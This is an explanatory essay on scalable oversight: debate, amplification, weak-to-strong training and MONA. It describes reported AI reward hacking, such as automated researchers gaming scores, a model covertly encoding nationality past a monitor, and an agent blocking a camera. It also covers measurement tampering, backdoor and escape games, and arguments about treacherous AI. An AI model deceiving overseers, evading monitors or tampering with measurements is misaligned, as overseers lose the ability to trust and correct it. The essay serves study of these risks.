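# Whether failures of scalable oversight lead to catastrophe or merely to uncompetitive systems

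## Two ways that supervision of a stronger AI can fail

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Dario Amodei and colleagues posed the problem in 2016, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still describes it in much the same way, as the problem of reliably supervising a system whose abilities may exceed those of its evaluator. The evaluator, or overseer, may be a person, another AI system, or a person with AI help. The capability gap is how much more able the supervised system is than its overseer. When oversight falls short, the system may do less than it could have. It may also learn to look good by misleading the overseer, and the developer then trusts it with important work because of scores that mean very little.

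Paul Christiano, then an AI alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that its overseer cannot follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse, which means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

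Overseers who reject designs they can't understand lose the ones for which they would want a superhuman physicist. If they approve such designs, they must judge them by results instead of by the argument, and an accelerator produces results only after somebody has paid for it. Christiano compared this to training an AI to run a company by rewarding it for profit, without caring how it makes its decisions. He saw serious safety problems in that, and wanted overseers to reward a proposal because they understand why it is good. He also expected the dilemma to arise early, because AI abilities are uneven and a system can be far ahead of people in one field while it lags behind them in many others.

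### How an overseer's judgments train a system

Developers steer chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the system's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method. Feedback from a user trains a reward model, which predicts how the user would score a piece of behaviour. The system being trained then makes many attempts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the system towards higher scores. A reward model is needed because people could never score every attempt, since learning even a single Atari game can take weeks of play.

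This loop measures whether the overseer, or a model of the overseer, judges the work to be good, not whether it is good.

When people can tell good work from bad, the difference between the two failures hardly matters. People can even train systems to do tasks that people cannot do, because checking is often easier than doing. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one can take exponentially long, but verifying one is quick. However, a yes-or-no answer can be as hard to check as to produce unless an explanation comes with it.

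This advantage does not grow as AI improves. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) graphs the difficulty of the tasks that AI can tackle, which keeps rising, against the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate, which does not. Programmers already miss many bugs in ordinary code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complex code. Reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks "beyond human scale". One could judge an economic policy by several years of growth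 figures, but training an AI on that feedback would be very slow.

### Methods for helping the overseer

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue over a question while a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In an idealized version with perfect play, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in the class PSPACE (problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes). This is far more than the judge could verify from an answer alone.

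In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the current AI system, and combines the answers. The system is then trained to produce the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five toy algorithmic tasks, using a hand-written program in place of the person. The system learned almost as fast as it did when trained on the true answers.

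Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modelling, which repeats reward-model training in stages. Developers first train AI assistants on narrow jobs that people can check, then use the assistants to help people judge a more capable system. If that system writes novels, for example, the assistants might summarize the plot and check the grammar. Whether the assistants' mistakes would grow or shrink from one stage to the next was an open question.

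Weak-to-strong training leaves the overseer exactly as weak as before. Developers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and hope that it picks up the intended task, which it may already represent internally, and not the weaker model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues score the result by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

recovered share = (strong model with weak supervision − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model with true answers − weak supervisor)

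A score of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means that it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. GPT-4, trained on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, typically recovered around half of the gap between these two levels on language tasks, but it did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

So far, none of these methods would reliably help the accelerator's overseer. Christiano imagined a person who knows no calculus judging a debate between two quantum physicists about an accelerator experiment, and found the prospect intimidating. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and considers it premature to rank the oversight methods for AI agents in production. Most of the existing experiments also suggest that the methods are not yet reliable. Engels and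 colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate did best at a fixed gap in playing strength, but that success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which weak language models could judge stronger ones in some conditions but failed once the gap became too large.

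A more recent result on weak-to-strong training is more encouraging. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem as autonomous researchers and raised the recovered share on a pair of small models to 0.97. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports a gain of only half a point, which is within the noise, when the team applied one of the best ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute this more to their simple set-up than to any deep limit, and they tried only one idea, so the production result is weak evidence either way.

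### Four results of bad oversight

The mildest result is performance loss, in which the system does less than it could have, or does it worse, without hiding it. The system stays within what its overseer can check, and its designs or reports are plainly no better than the overseer could have produced. The refused accelerator is another example. The developer and its customers will notice performance loss, but nobody may know how large it is, because nobody has seen the better design in use.

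Poor work can also look good. Leike and colleagues reproduce a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new system against it from scratch. During training, the reward model's score rose while the real game score plummeted. The system had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and could have done so without representing its own play as bad. The experimenters could see the problem because Atari games come with a true score. A developer whose system drafts economic policy has no true score to check, and may learn of the trouble only from the consequences, if at all.

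In deliberate deception, the system also has the information that its answer is flawed, and gives the answer anyway because it scores well. This need not involve malice. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the system to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write answers that earn high marks, even while knowing that they are wrong. If R is the reward that the overseer gives and R* is the reward that a perfectly accurate overseer would give, a system that can predict R − R* can learn to collect reward where the overseer errs in the system's favour.

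A developer would probably miss the deception, because a deceptive answer and an honest mistake can be word for word the same, and the overseer accepted both. Anthropic is therefore interested in methods that examine the model's internals for signs of whether it is answering honestly, without relying on the overseer's own guess at the right answer.

In measurement tampering, the system changes the readings an overseer relies on instead of the facts they are meant to measure. Leike and colleagues write that a system might interfere with the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations fed into it, the code that runs it, or the memory that holds the reward. Their example is Super Mario World, where a player can execute arbitrary code from inside the game, so a system could in theory give itself a higher score. In 2018 they called the existing examples somewhat contrived. A wiser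 overseer does not help if the readings are false, so the developer instead has to secure the software and hardware that produce them. The developer can detect tampering only if the system cannot reach some of the readings.

Deliberate deception and measurement tampering make up deceptive failure, in which the system scores well by misleading the overseer or interfering with the measurement. Poor work that looks good falls between deceptive failure and performance loss. It misleads the overseer and, unlike performance loss, is not visible to people, but possibly nothing in the system is aimed at misleading anyone.

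Researchers use the broader term reward hacking when a system gets a high training score in a way its designers did not intend. Anthropic's automated researchers did this in several ways. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether code was correct, but it ran the code against some tests and read off the result. The human researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often the agents could submit results suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks returned.

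It is good news that people caught these hacks, but the team had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, and its members could still follow what the agents had done. Anthropic warns that these conditions may not last, since most alignment problems are less neat and future models' ideas could be much harder to verify. Any list of known hacks also leaves out those that nobody noticed.

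### What decides the outcome

Given enough examples, training can average out many of an overseer's random errors. But a system can learn to exploit systematic errors, which recur under recognizable conditions, such as when a reviewer always trusts a confident tone.

It will learn to do so only if training rewards it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and often a fair proxy for real benefit. A system trained hard on satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Much depends on whether people keep giving feedback during training, because they can then spot an exploit and penalize it. In the Atari experiment, the reward model was frozen and went on rewarding the same mistake.

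Supervision can also fail in how the learned behaviour generalizes to situations outside training. Burns and colleagues hoped that a strong model would go beyond its supervisor's errors, and to a degree it did. But Leike worries that a system may come to recognize, better than its overseers can, which tasks they are able to check, and behave well only on those.

Misjudging an AI's work is far less dangerous in a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions cannot do serious harm before developers retrain the system. In a simulation, a mistake can at worst force a restart, but a personal assistant cannot take back an email, and a robot can injure a bystander.

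Finally, a developer can hold back from speeding up only as long as its rivals do too. This is why Christiano wants safe AI to be competitive, meaning that it costs only slightly more than the best system built without regard to safety and is almost as capable.

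## When a weak overseer produces only a weak assistant

An overseer who rejects an accelerator design because the physics is too hard loses only the accelerator. Perhaps most oversight failures could be like this. If a system only does what its overseer has reason to approve of, a poor overseer gets a poor assistant, notices, and looks for a better method. Christiano made an early case for this hope in 2014, when he proposed approval-directed agents.

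### Agents that do what their overseer would approve of

An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the version closest to today's machine learning, the overseer rates only some actions, and the agent learns to predict the ratings and acts on its predictions the rest of the time.

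Christiano contrasted approval-directed agents with goal-directed agents, which take whatever action they expect to bring about some outcome. In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the move it thinks most likely to win. An approval-directed agent plays the move its overseer would think best, so if the overseer is a mediocre player, the agent passes up strong moves that the overseer would mistake for blunders. It also can't play good moves that it fails to find. Every action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how good the agent's decisions can be.

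An agent no more capable than its overseer can still be useful, because an AI can be far cheaper and faster than a person. The overseer also need not stay weak. Christiano wanted developers to start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improve both together, with AI assistants helping at each stage. The overseer would then need to be only slightly more able than the agent. This assumes informed oversight, in which the overseer can find out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is.

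Developers will get some details wrong whichever kind of agent they build. If they discovered that a goal-directed agent was pursuing user satisfaction instead of real benefit, they would change its goal, and it would then collect fewer high ratings. The agent therefore has a reason to hide the difference, and it becomes worse as it becomes more capable.

Christiano expected that an approval-directed agent with an apathetic overseer, who rates proposals carelessly, would become careless too, but would not pursue a distorted version of the overseer's values with all its ability. It would conceal mistakes only if the overseer approved of concealment. If the agent turned out to be much more intelligent than expected, most of that intelligence would go to waste. Developers could fix such problems by trial and error, which is why Christiano wrote that approval-direction seems to "fail gracefully".

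A bad rating rule can still do damage. Christiano imagined an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that the agent thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes its overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives the best available action a 1 and every other action a 0, the agent drives across, because that is 99% likely to be the best action. Under this rule, a needless detour and a fatal fall both score 0. The overseer can fix this by penalizing the fall far more heavily, but has to think of doing so before the agent reaches the bridge.

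A more serious objection concerns the overseer's mistakes. One commenter pointed out that an agent which searches through every possible action will find one whose description brainwashes the overseer into approving it. Christiano had also conceded that an overseer may give high ratings to actions they don't understand, and that an agent that maximizes approval might find those actions and take them. He wanted the overseer to be smarter than the process that proposes actions, and he wanted approval to govern the agent's thinking as well as its actions. The agent would take each step of reasoning because the overseer would approve of it, and no sensible overseer would approve of a search for their own blind spots.

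However, developers don't write a modern system's reasoning steps. Training selects for outputs that get high ratings and doesn't specify how the system produces them. Christiano at first thought that a search that judges agents only by their behaviour probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. He later added a note that it probably could, and that his main priority was to make this work or understand exactly what prevented it. The claim about graceful failure depends on whether training does produce such agents, because a system that has learned to pursue high ratings for their own sake is a goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal, even if it behaves for a long time like one that only consults its overseer's opinion.

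### Training that looks only one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned part of this idea into a training method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), and tested it. They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system needs at least two actions to collect undeserved reward. An everyday equivalent is blocking a security camera and then stealing something.

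Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the reward that follows it. In a situation s, the system learns to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected total of all later rewards

where r is the reward for the action itself. Under MONA, it learns to maximize

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Rewards that arrive later make no difference. If blocking a camera lets the system collect double reward ten steps later, ordinary training strengthens the habit of blocking cameras. MONA strengthens it only if the overseer thinks that blocking the camera is a good idea. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the cheating, and only has to see no point in the action. The system can still learn long plans, as long as each step makes sense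 to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three environments, two of which had two steps and used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the coding environment, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and then for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivially easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward and did much better on the separate tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They believe this subtly affected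 what it learned.

In the loan environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten text. A second model, the monitor, penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality in ways the monitor didn't catch. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances in a more doubtful tone than a Welsh applicant's identical finances.

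The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was behaving perfectly. But when the researchers changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality had little effect on its performance.

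Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a simple grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can score twice by pushing another box in front of the camera. The agent trained to look one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera. In a later experiment, the team used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so.

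The researchers also weakened the overseer by adding random noise to its estimates of future value. The one-step agent then did the task less consistently, and they had to let it look further ahead to restore good performance. Here a weaker overseer produced a weaker assistant. However, this is a mild test, because random noise gives an agent no consistent mistake to exploit.

### What MONA gives up

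A system trained with MONA won't learn strategies its overseer would never have thought worth trying, even very good ones. Farquhar and colleagues think such a system would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn a move like "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder and only later understood it was brilliant.

Almost by definition, MONA collects less measured reward than ordinary training. Whether this is a real loss depends on how well the reward measures what people want. In Go, the loss is real because the reward is for winning, which is the goal. In the coding environment, ordinary training's extra reward came from useless tests, and MONA produced the better programmer. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on then-current systems, because developers could probably still detect and patch reward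 hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

Letting the overseer look at results to recover the lost performance can bring back reward hacking. In the loan environment, the researchers passed the rewritten application to a frozen model, which made the loan decision, and used the outcome as the approval score. The model in training soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model inferred it, even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

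Asking better-informed people to predict the results can go wrong in the same way. The researchers imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market, where traders bet on how well an action will turn out. Traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention the reason. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the cheating, as in the accelerator dilemma.

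MONA can't prevent cheating that takes a single step. A system trained with it still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate its current step. In the coding environment, a model could write a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. A chatbot can flatter its user in one reply. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough that the system can't do anything very dangerous in one, and nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system.

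Most of these experiments used an overseer that was accurate about what it judged. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested overseers that had learned their judgments from data. In the original team's published results for a neural network agent, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA training with a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. An agent trained with Heath's best learned overseer also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

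That looks like pure performance loss, but the experiment is too small to be strong evidence. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, while the original team used about a million, and he attributes the low score to the short training. The short training also weakens the encouraging result on cheating, because an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn how to cheat at it. Heath's overseer also included a component for predicting this particular kind of cheating, which a real overseer might never have seen before.

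### What weak supervision costs a cooperative model

Other experiments keep the training method unchanged and measure how much of a strong model's ability is lost under weak supervision. In Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong tests on language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap between its weak supervisor's performance and what it could achieve when trained on correct answers. For example, if a weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and a strong model trained on correct answers would get 90% right, recovering half of the gap gives the strong model a score of 75%, a loss of 15 points.

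The strong model in these experiments learned from the examples it got and wasn't deceptive, so we can learn a lot from the results about performance loss and almost nothing about deceptive failure. Even the performance loss can be hard for the supervisor to detect, because the weak model will mark the strong model's answers as correct where they copy its own mistakes. Burns and colleagues could measure the loss because they had the true answers.

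Collecting more answers from the weak supervisor won't necessarily produce a stronger assistant. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the strong model (the student) does best with an intermediate number of examples from the weak one (the teacher). It cites experiments from 2025 in which training language models on more examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than the teacher. Presumably the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. The paper's own analysis uses simple statistical models as students, and these can't try to mislead anyone.

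A weak supervisor may do better by giving advice. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticizes a stronger model's answer and the stronger model revises it. The weak model only has to suggest a useful direction, not solve the problem or decide whether the answer is right. This improved strong models on tests of reasoning and alignment without further training. The researchers then trained strong models on the better critiques, and they did better on a test of following instructions and a set of difficult science questions. Reliable improvement depended on the quality of the critiques.

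A weak critic helps a strong model instead of making its work worse, which is encouraging evidence for the mild outcome. But the method works only if the strong model uses the advice to improve its answer. A model trying to hide a flaw could fix the problems the critic noticed and leave in those the critic missed, and its work would look better after every round.

In debate experiments, one model argues for the wrong answer because researchers assign the two debaters opposite sides, as Kenton and colleagues did in their 2024 tests of weak judges. The debaters who misled the judge did so on instruction, and the judge knew that one of the two was wrong. A real overseer often sees a single answer from a single system, with no warning that it may be wrong.

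### When the stronger model tries to win

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made the contest explicit. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it, and they told the overseen side to win. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has a rating of G in a particular game and its opponent has a rating of H, then

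chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

The researchers measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They then fitted lines showing how skill on each side of each game rises with general ability. These lines matter because a 400-point gap in general ability can become a larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

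Their main estimates concern nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each have a 70% chance of success will both succeed only 49% of the time. The table gives the estimated chance of success for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game.

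| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one secret enemy by discussion and vote | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden flaw in a program | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

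Debate has the highest estimated success rate of the games, at 51.7%. But a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, so the judge gained almost nothing from the debate. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so debate's higher rate does not show that it works better. Better judges did better but stronger debaters did not, which gives a developer some reason to invest in judges.

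When the overseer loses one of these games, a program with a hidden flaw passes inspection or the fictional AI escapes. The overseer's judgment doesn't limit the assistant's ability, so the assistant can be strong even when the overseer is weak.

There are good reasons not to treat the percentages as forecasts. Engels and colleagues got them by extending the fitted lines, not by running chains of models that oversee one another. The wargame is role-play in which another language model decides what happens, and a model that can describe an escape may be unable to carry one out. In Backdoor Code, more capable models succeeded more often because their sabotaged programs were more likely to work, not because they hid the flaw better. The deception was also prompted, so the experiments can show what might happen if a system tries to defeat its overseer, but not how often a system would try.

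### Can an overseer be weak and still safe?

Michael Cohen and Christiano argued about this in the comments on Cohen's post *The “AI Debate” Debate*. Cohen's main fear about debate was that a debater might trick the human operator into running code that takes over the world and settles the debate in that debater's favour. He thought the likelihood of this depended on how far ahead the system plans. He was fairly sure that a chatbot that cares only about the operator's next reply would never construct an argument that dangerous. He thought a chatbot planning over the next million replies would very likely try to take over, and he didn't rule it out for one planning over a thousand.

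Cohen therefore suggested starting with a short horizon and lengthening it slowly until the debates become useful. His preferred solution was to seal the operator in a room and end the debate when the operator leaves. A debater would then gain nothing from code the operator ran outside, because the debate would already be over. This resembles MONA, which also doesn't reward the system for what happens later.

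With that danger out of the way, Cohen wasn't very worried that human judges might be unable to follow the arguments. He didn't know whether they could, but if they couldn't, "it's not an existential failure mode". Developers could try debate, adjust the rules to try to make it work, and give up if it never did.

Christiano thought that a scheme like debate was unlikely to be safe unless it was also roughly competitive. Debate relies on aligned agents (ones that are not working against their overseers) to guide the training of the next agent. If their honest answers are as good as anything a malicious agent could produce, the overseer can use them to keep a malicious agent under control. Otherwise, the overseer is in much the same position as a person trying to supervise a far smarter AI alone. Training can't penalize treachery that nobody recognizes, so Christiano expected the agent in training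 to end up killing its operators, at least in the limit. On this view, an aligned agent that is too weak makes debate dangerous as well as less useful.

Cohen replied that this seemed to assume that any learning agent will turn treacherous whenever it can. He thought developers might be able to design an agent with no inclination to treachery, even when nobody would catch it. Christiano asked how developers could avoid deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, if the overseer can't keep up with the system. The only obvious way he could think of was not to use machine learning.

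Cohen also pointed out that the overseer only has to match the system it oversees, not the best systems of other developers. A developer could therefore limit its system to the overseer's level and accept a weak but safe assistant. Christiano answered that it was unclear how to do this in a stable way. The two also disagreed about how far ahead of its rivals the leading developer was likely to be.

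Cohen's position requires that developers can set how far ahead a system plans, and that the system has no aims of its own that extend further. These are demanding requirements. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, MONA removes only the incentive for multi-step cheating that reinforcement learning creates. A model may still cheat over several steps because of something it learned elsewhere in training.

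Another commenter doubted that even the shortest horizon is safe. A chatbot that can print as much as it likes might have a reason to set something dangerous in motion now to secure the reply it wants later, if there is a small chance that its operators will go on holiday and leave the keyboard unplugged. Cohen answered that he was imagining a chatbot that prints one word at a time, which the commenter agreed was probably safe but called totally useless. Cohen accepted that it would be useless. He thought the real issue was whether, as the horizon lengthens, a chatbot becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, but neither of them had evidence on that.

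Developers who tinker with debate need some way to tell when it has started to work. They can check the judges' verdicts on questions with known answers, but on questions that are beyond the judges, they may be unable to tell whether a change has made the judges better informed or only made the debaters more persuasive. This does little harm as long as nobody relies on the verdicts, but debate is meant to produce verdicts that people can rely on.

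Christiano's argument assumes that training pushes hard enough to find treachery and that treachery is rewarded. It relies heavily on his phrase "in the limit", since real training stops short of the limit. MONA is also some evidence against him, because it prevented multi-step cheating without making the overseer more able. But the loan experiment supports him where training is ordinary. The monitor there was too weak to notice a change of tone, and the model found that weakness through ordinary training without being told to look for it.

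## Random errors, systematic errors and the pressure of optimization

In the loan experiment, ordinary training found a blind spot in the monitor, but this doesn't explain why a few mistaken ratings should do so much harm. Neural networks cope well with bad data, so one might expect an overseer who is wrong 5% of the time to produce a system that is about 5% worse.

Zack Davis raises this objection in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about AI alignment, and Doomimir, who is not. Simplicia points out that an image classifier can learn from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings wouldn't also cause only "a small performance reduction, rather than … death".

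### Errors that cancel out and errors that a system learns

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) describes networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with twenty noisy labels added for each clean one. If the noise falls evenly on the ten digits, the right digit gets three of the 21 labels, two noisy and one clean, and each wrong digit gets two. This lead is narrow, but it recurs across the whole collection, so the network can learn it.

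The researchers also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits. The networks did about as well as before until the most common wrong digit was almost as common as the right one. Errors can therefore be quite lopsided and do little harm, as long as the right answer remains the most common.

Human ratings don't always meet this condition. Davis's dialogue ends before Doomimir answers, but in the comments the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed to what he considered the standard reply, item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues there that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of how people will rate an answer then includes their mistakes, so a system that learns the ratings perfectly also learns the mistakes. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly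 maximized such ratings would kill the people who gave them.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre told Wentworth that he really did not understand this item. It combines a claim about learning with a claim about maximizing, and a small example can separate the two.

Suppose volunteers label photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and get 20% of the labels wrong. If their errors are random, they will label about 800 of 1,000 photographs of a poisonous species "poisonous" and 200 "edible". A classifier that learns the more common label for each species will be right every time, and so outperform the volunteers.

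Now suppose the volunteers make no random errors but always mistake one poisonous species, which makes up 20% of the photographs, for an edible one. The classifier learns to label that species edible, and more photographs only make the classifier more confident. It is still right 80% of the time, like the volunteers. So far the damage is proportional to the error, as Simplicia expected.

But suppose somebody rewards a foraging robot for every mushroom that the classifier calls edible. If the misjudged species grows in big clumps beside the path, the robot will learn to fill its basket there. The classifier is as accurate on each species as before, but now almost everything it approves is poisonous. If the volunteers had made only random errors, the robot would have had no such mistake to find.

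### Picking the best of many

The simplest way to search for highly rated outputs is best-of-n sampling, in which a system produces n outputs and the developer keeps the one that the reward model rates highest. Suppose one output in 1,000 is so overrated that it scores above every fairly rated output. The developer will then keep an overrated output whenever the n outputs include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

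| Outputs to choose from (n) | Chance that an overrated one is available |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The system and the reward model are the same in every row. If the developer checks 100 random outputs by hand, there is a 90% chance that none of them is overrated and the reward model looks excellent. But when the reward model has 1,000 outputs to choose from, it picks an overrated one more than half the time.

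Reinforcement learning can search much further, because each round of training starts from the outputs that the last round made more common. An output that the original system would almost never have produced can become the trained system's usual answer.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. In machine learning, over-optimization means pushing up a measured reward so far that true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020 when they trained a language model to write summaries. People liked the summaries more after a little training against the reward model, but less and less as that training continued. The most heavily optimized summaries were full of triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

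Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's judgments, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the gold model's scores for the language models' outputs.

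They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(x) log(π(x) ÷ π₀(x))

Here π(x) is the probability that the trained model produces output x, π₀(x) is the probability that the starting model produces it, and the sum runs over all outputs. KL is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the trained model often produces things that the starting model hardly ever would. The distance d is the square root of KL. The true reward R, counted from zero at the starting model, followed

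R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α describes how much true reward the model gains as it moves away from the starting model, and β describes how much the reward model's flaws reduce this gain. Both depend on the method and on the reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling does best at d = 2, where the true reward is 1. At d = 4, the gain is gone, and beyond that the outputs are worse than those of the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak in this example comes at about 150 outputs.

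Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the true reward well. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

The two constants roughly correspond to the two kinds of error. If a reward model's rating is the true quality plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed, the share of any measured gain that is real is

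Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and noise vary equally, half of the gain is real. The developer gets less than the ratings promise, but true quality never falls as the ratings rise. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall mainly to another kind of error. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the reward model's training data, so it goes on rewarding length well past the point where length helps. This is mostly what β captures.

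One of their results is reassuring about the capability gap. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion parameters did, and the true reward of both peaked at almost the same distance. But they compared only two sizes, both small by current standards. Wentworth had heard from people who train models on human feedback that larger models exploit raters' mistakes more. Davis asked for details and suspected that the problem was ordinary over-optimization, like the "pls halp" example.

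Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment algorithms, which train the language model directly on people's preferences between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are used in place of the true reward. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

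### Rare but enormous errors

A natural remedy is to keep the trained model close to its starting point. Developers commonly do this by maximizing

average reward − λ × KL

where λ sets how heavily the training penalizes distance. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect on true reward as stopping early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether such a penalty can guarantee a good result, and proved that this depends on how large the rarest errors are.

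The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error in its rating. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does for stock market returns. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward, however high, there is a model that achieves it while staying arbitrarily close to the base model.

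The proof constructs such a model by making outputs with a reward above t slightly more common, so that they appear with probability c/t for some constant c. They then add at least about c to the average reward. The cost in KL is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t) ÷ F(t))

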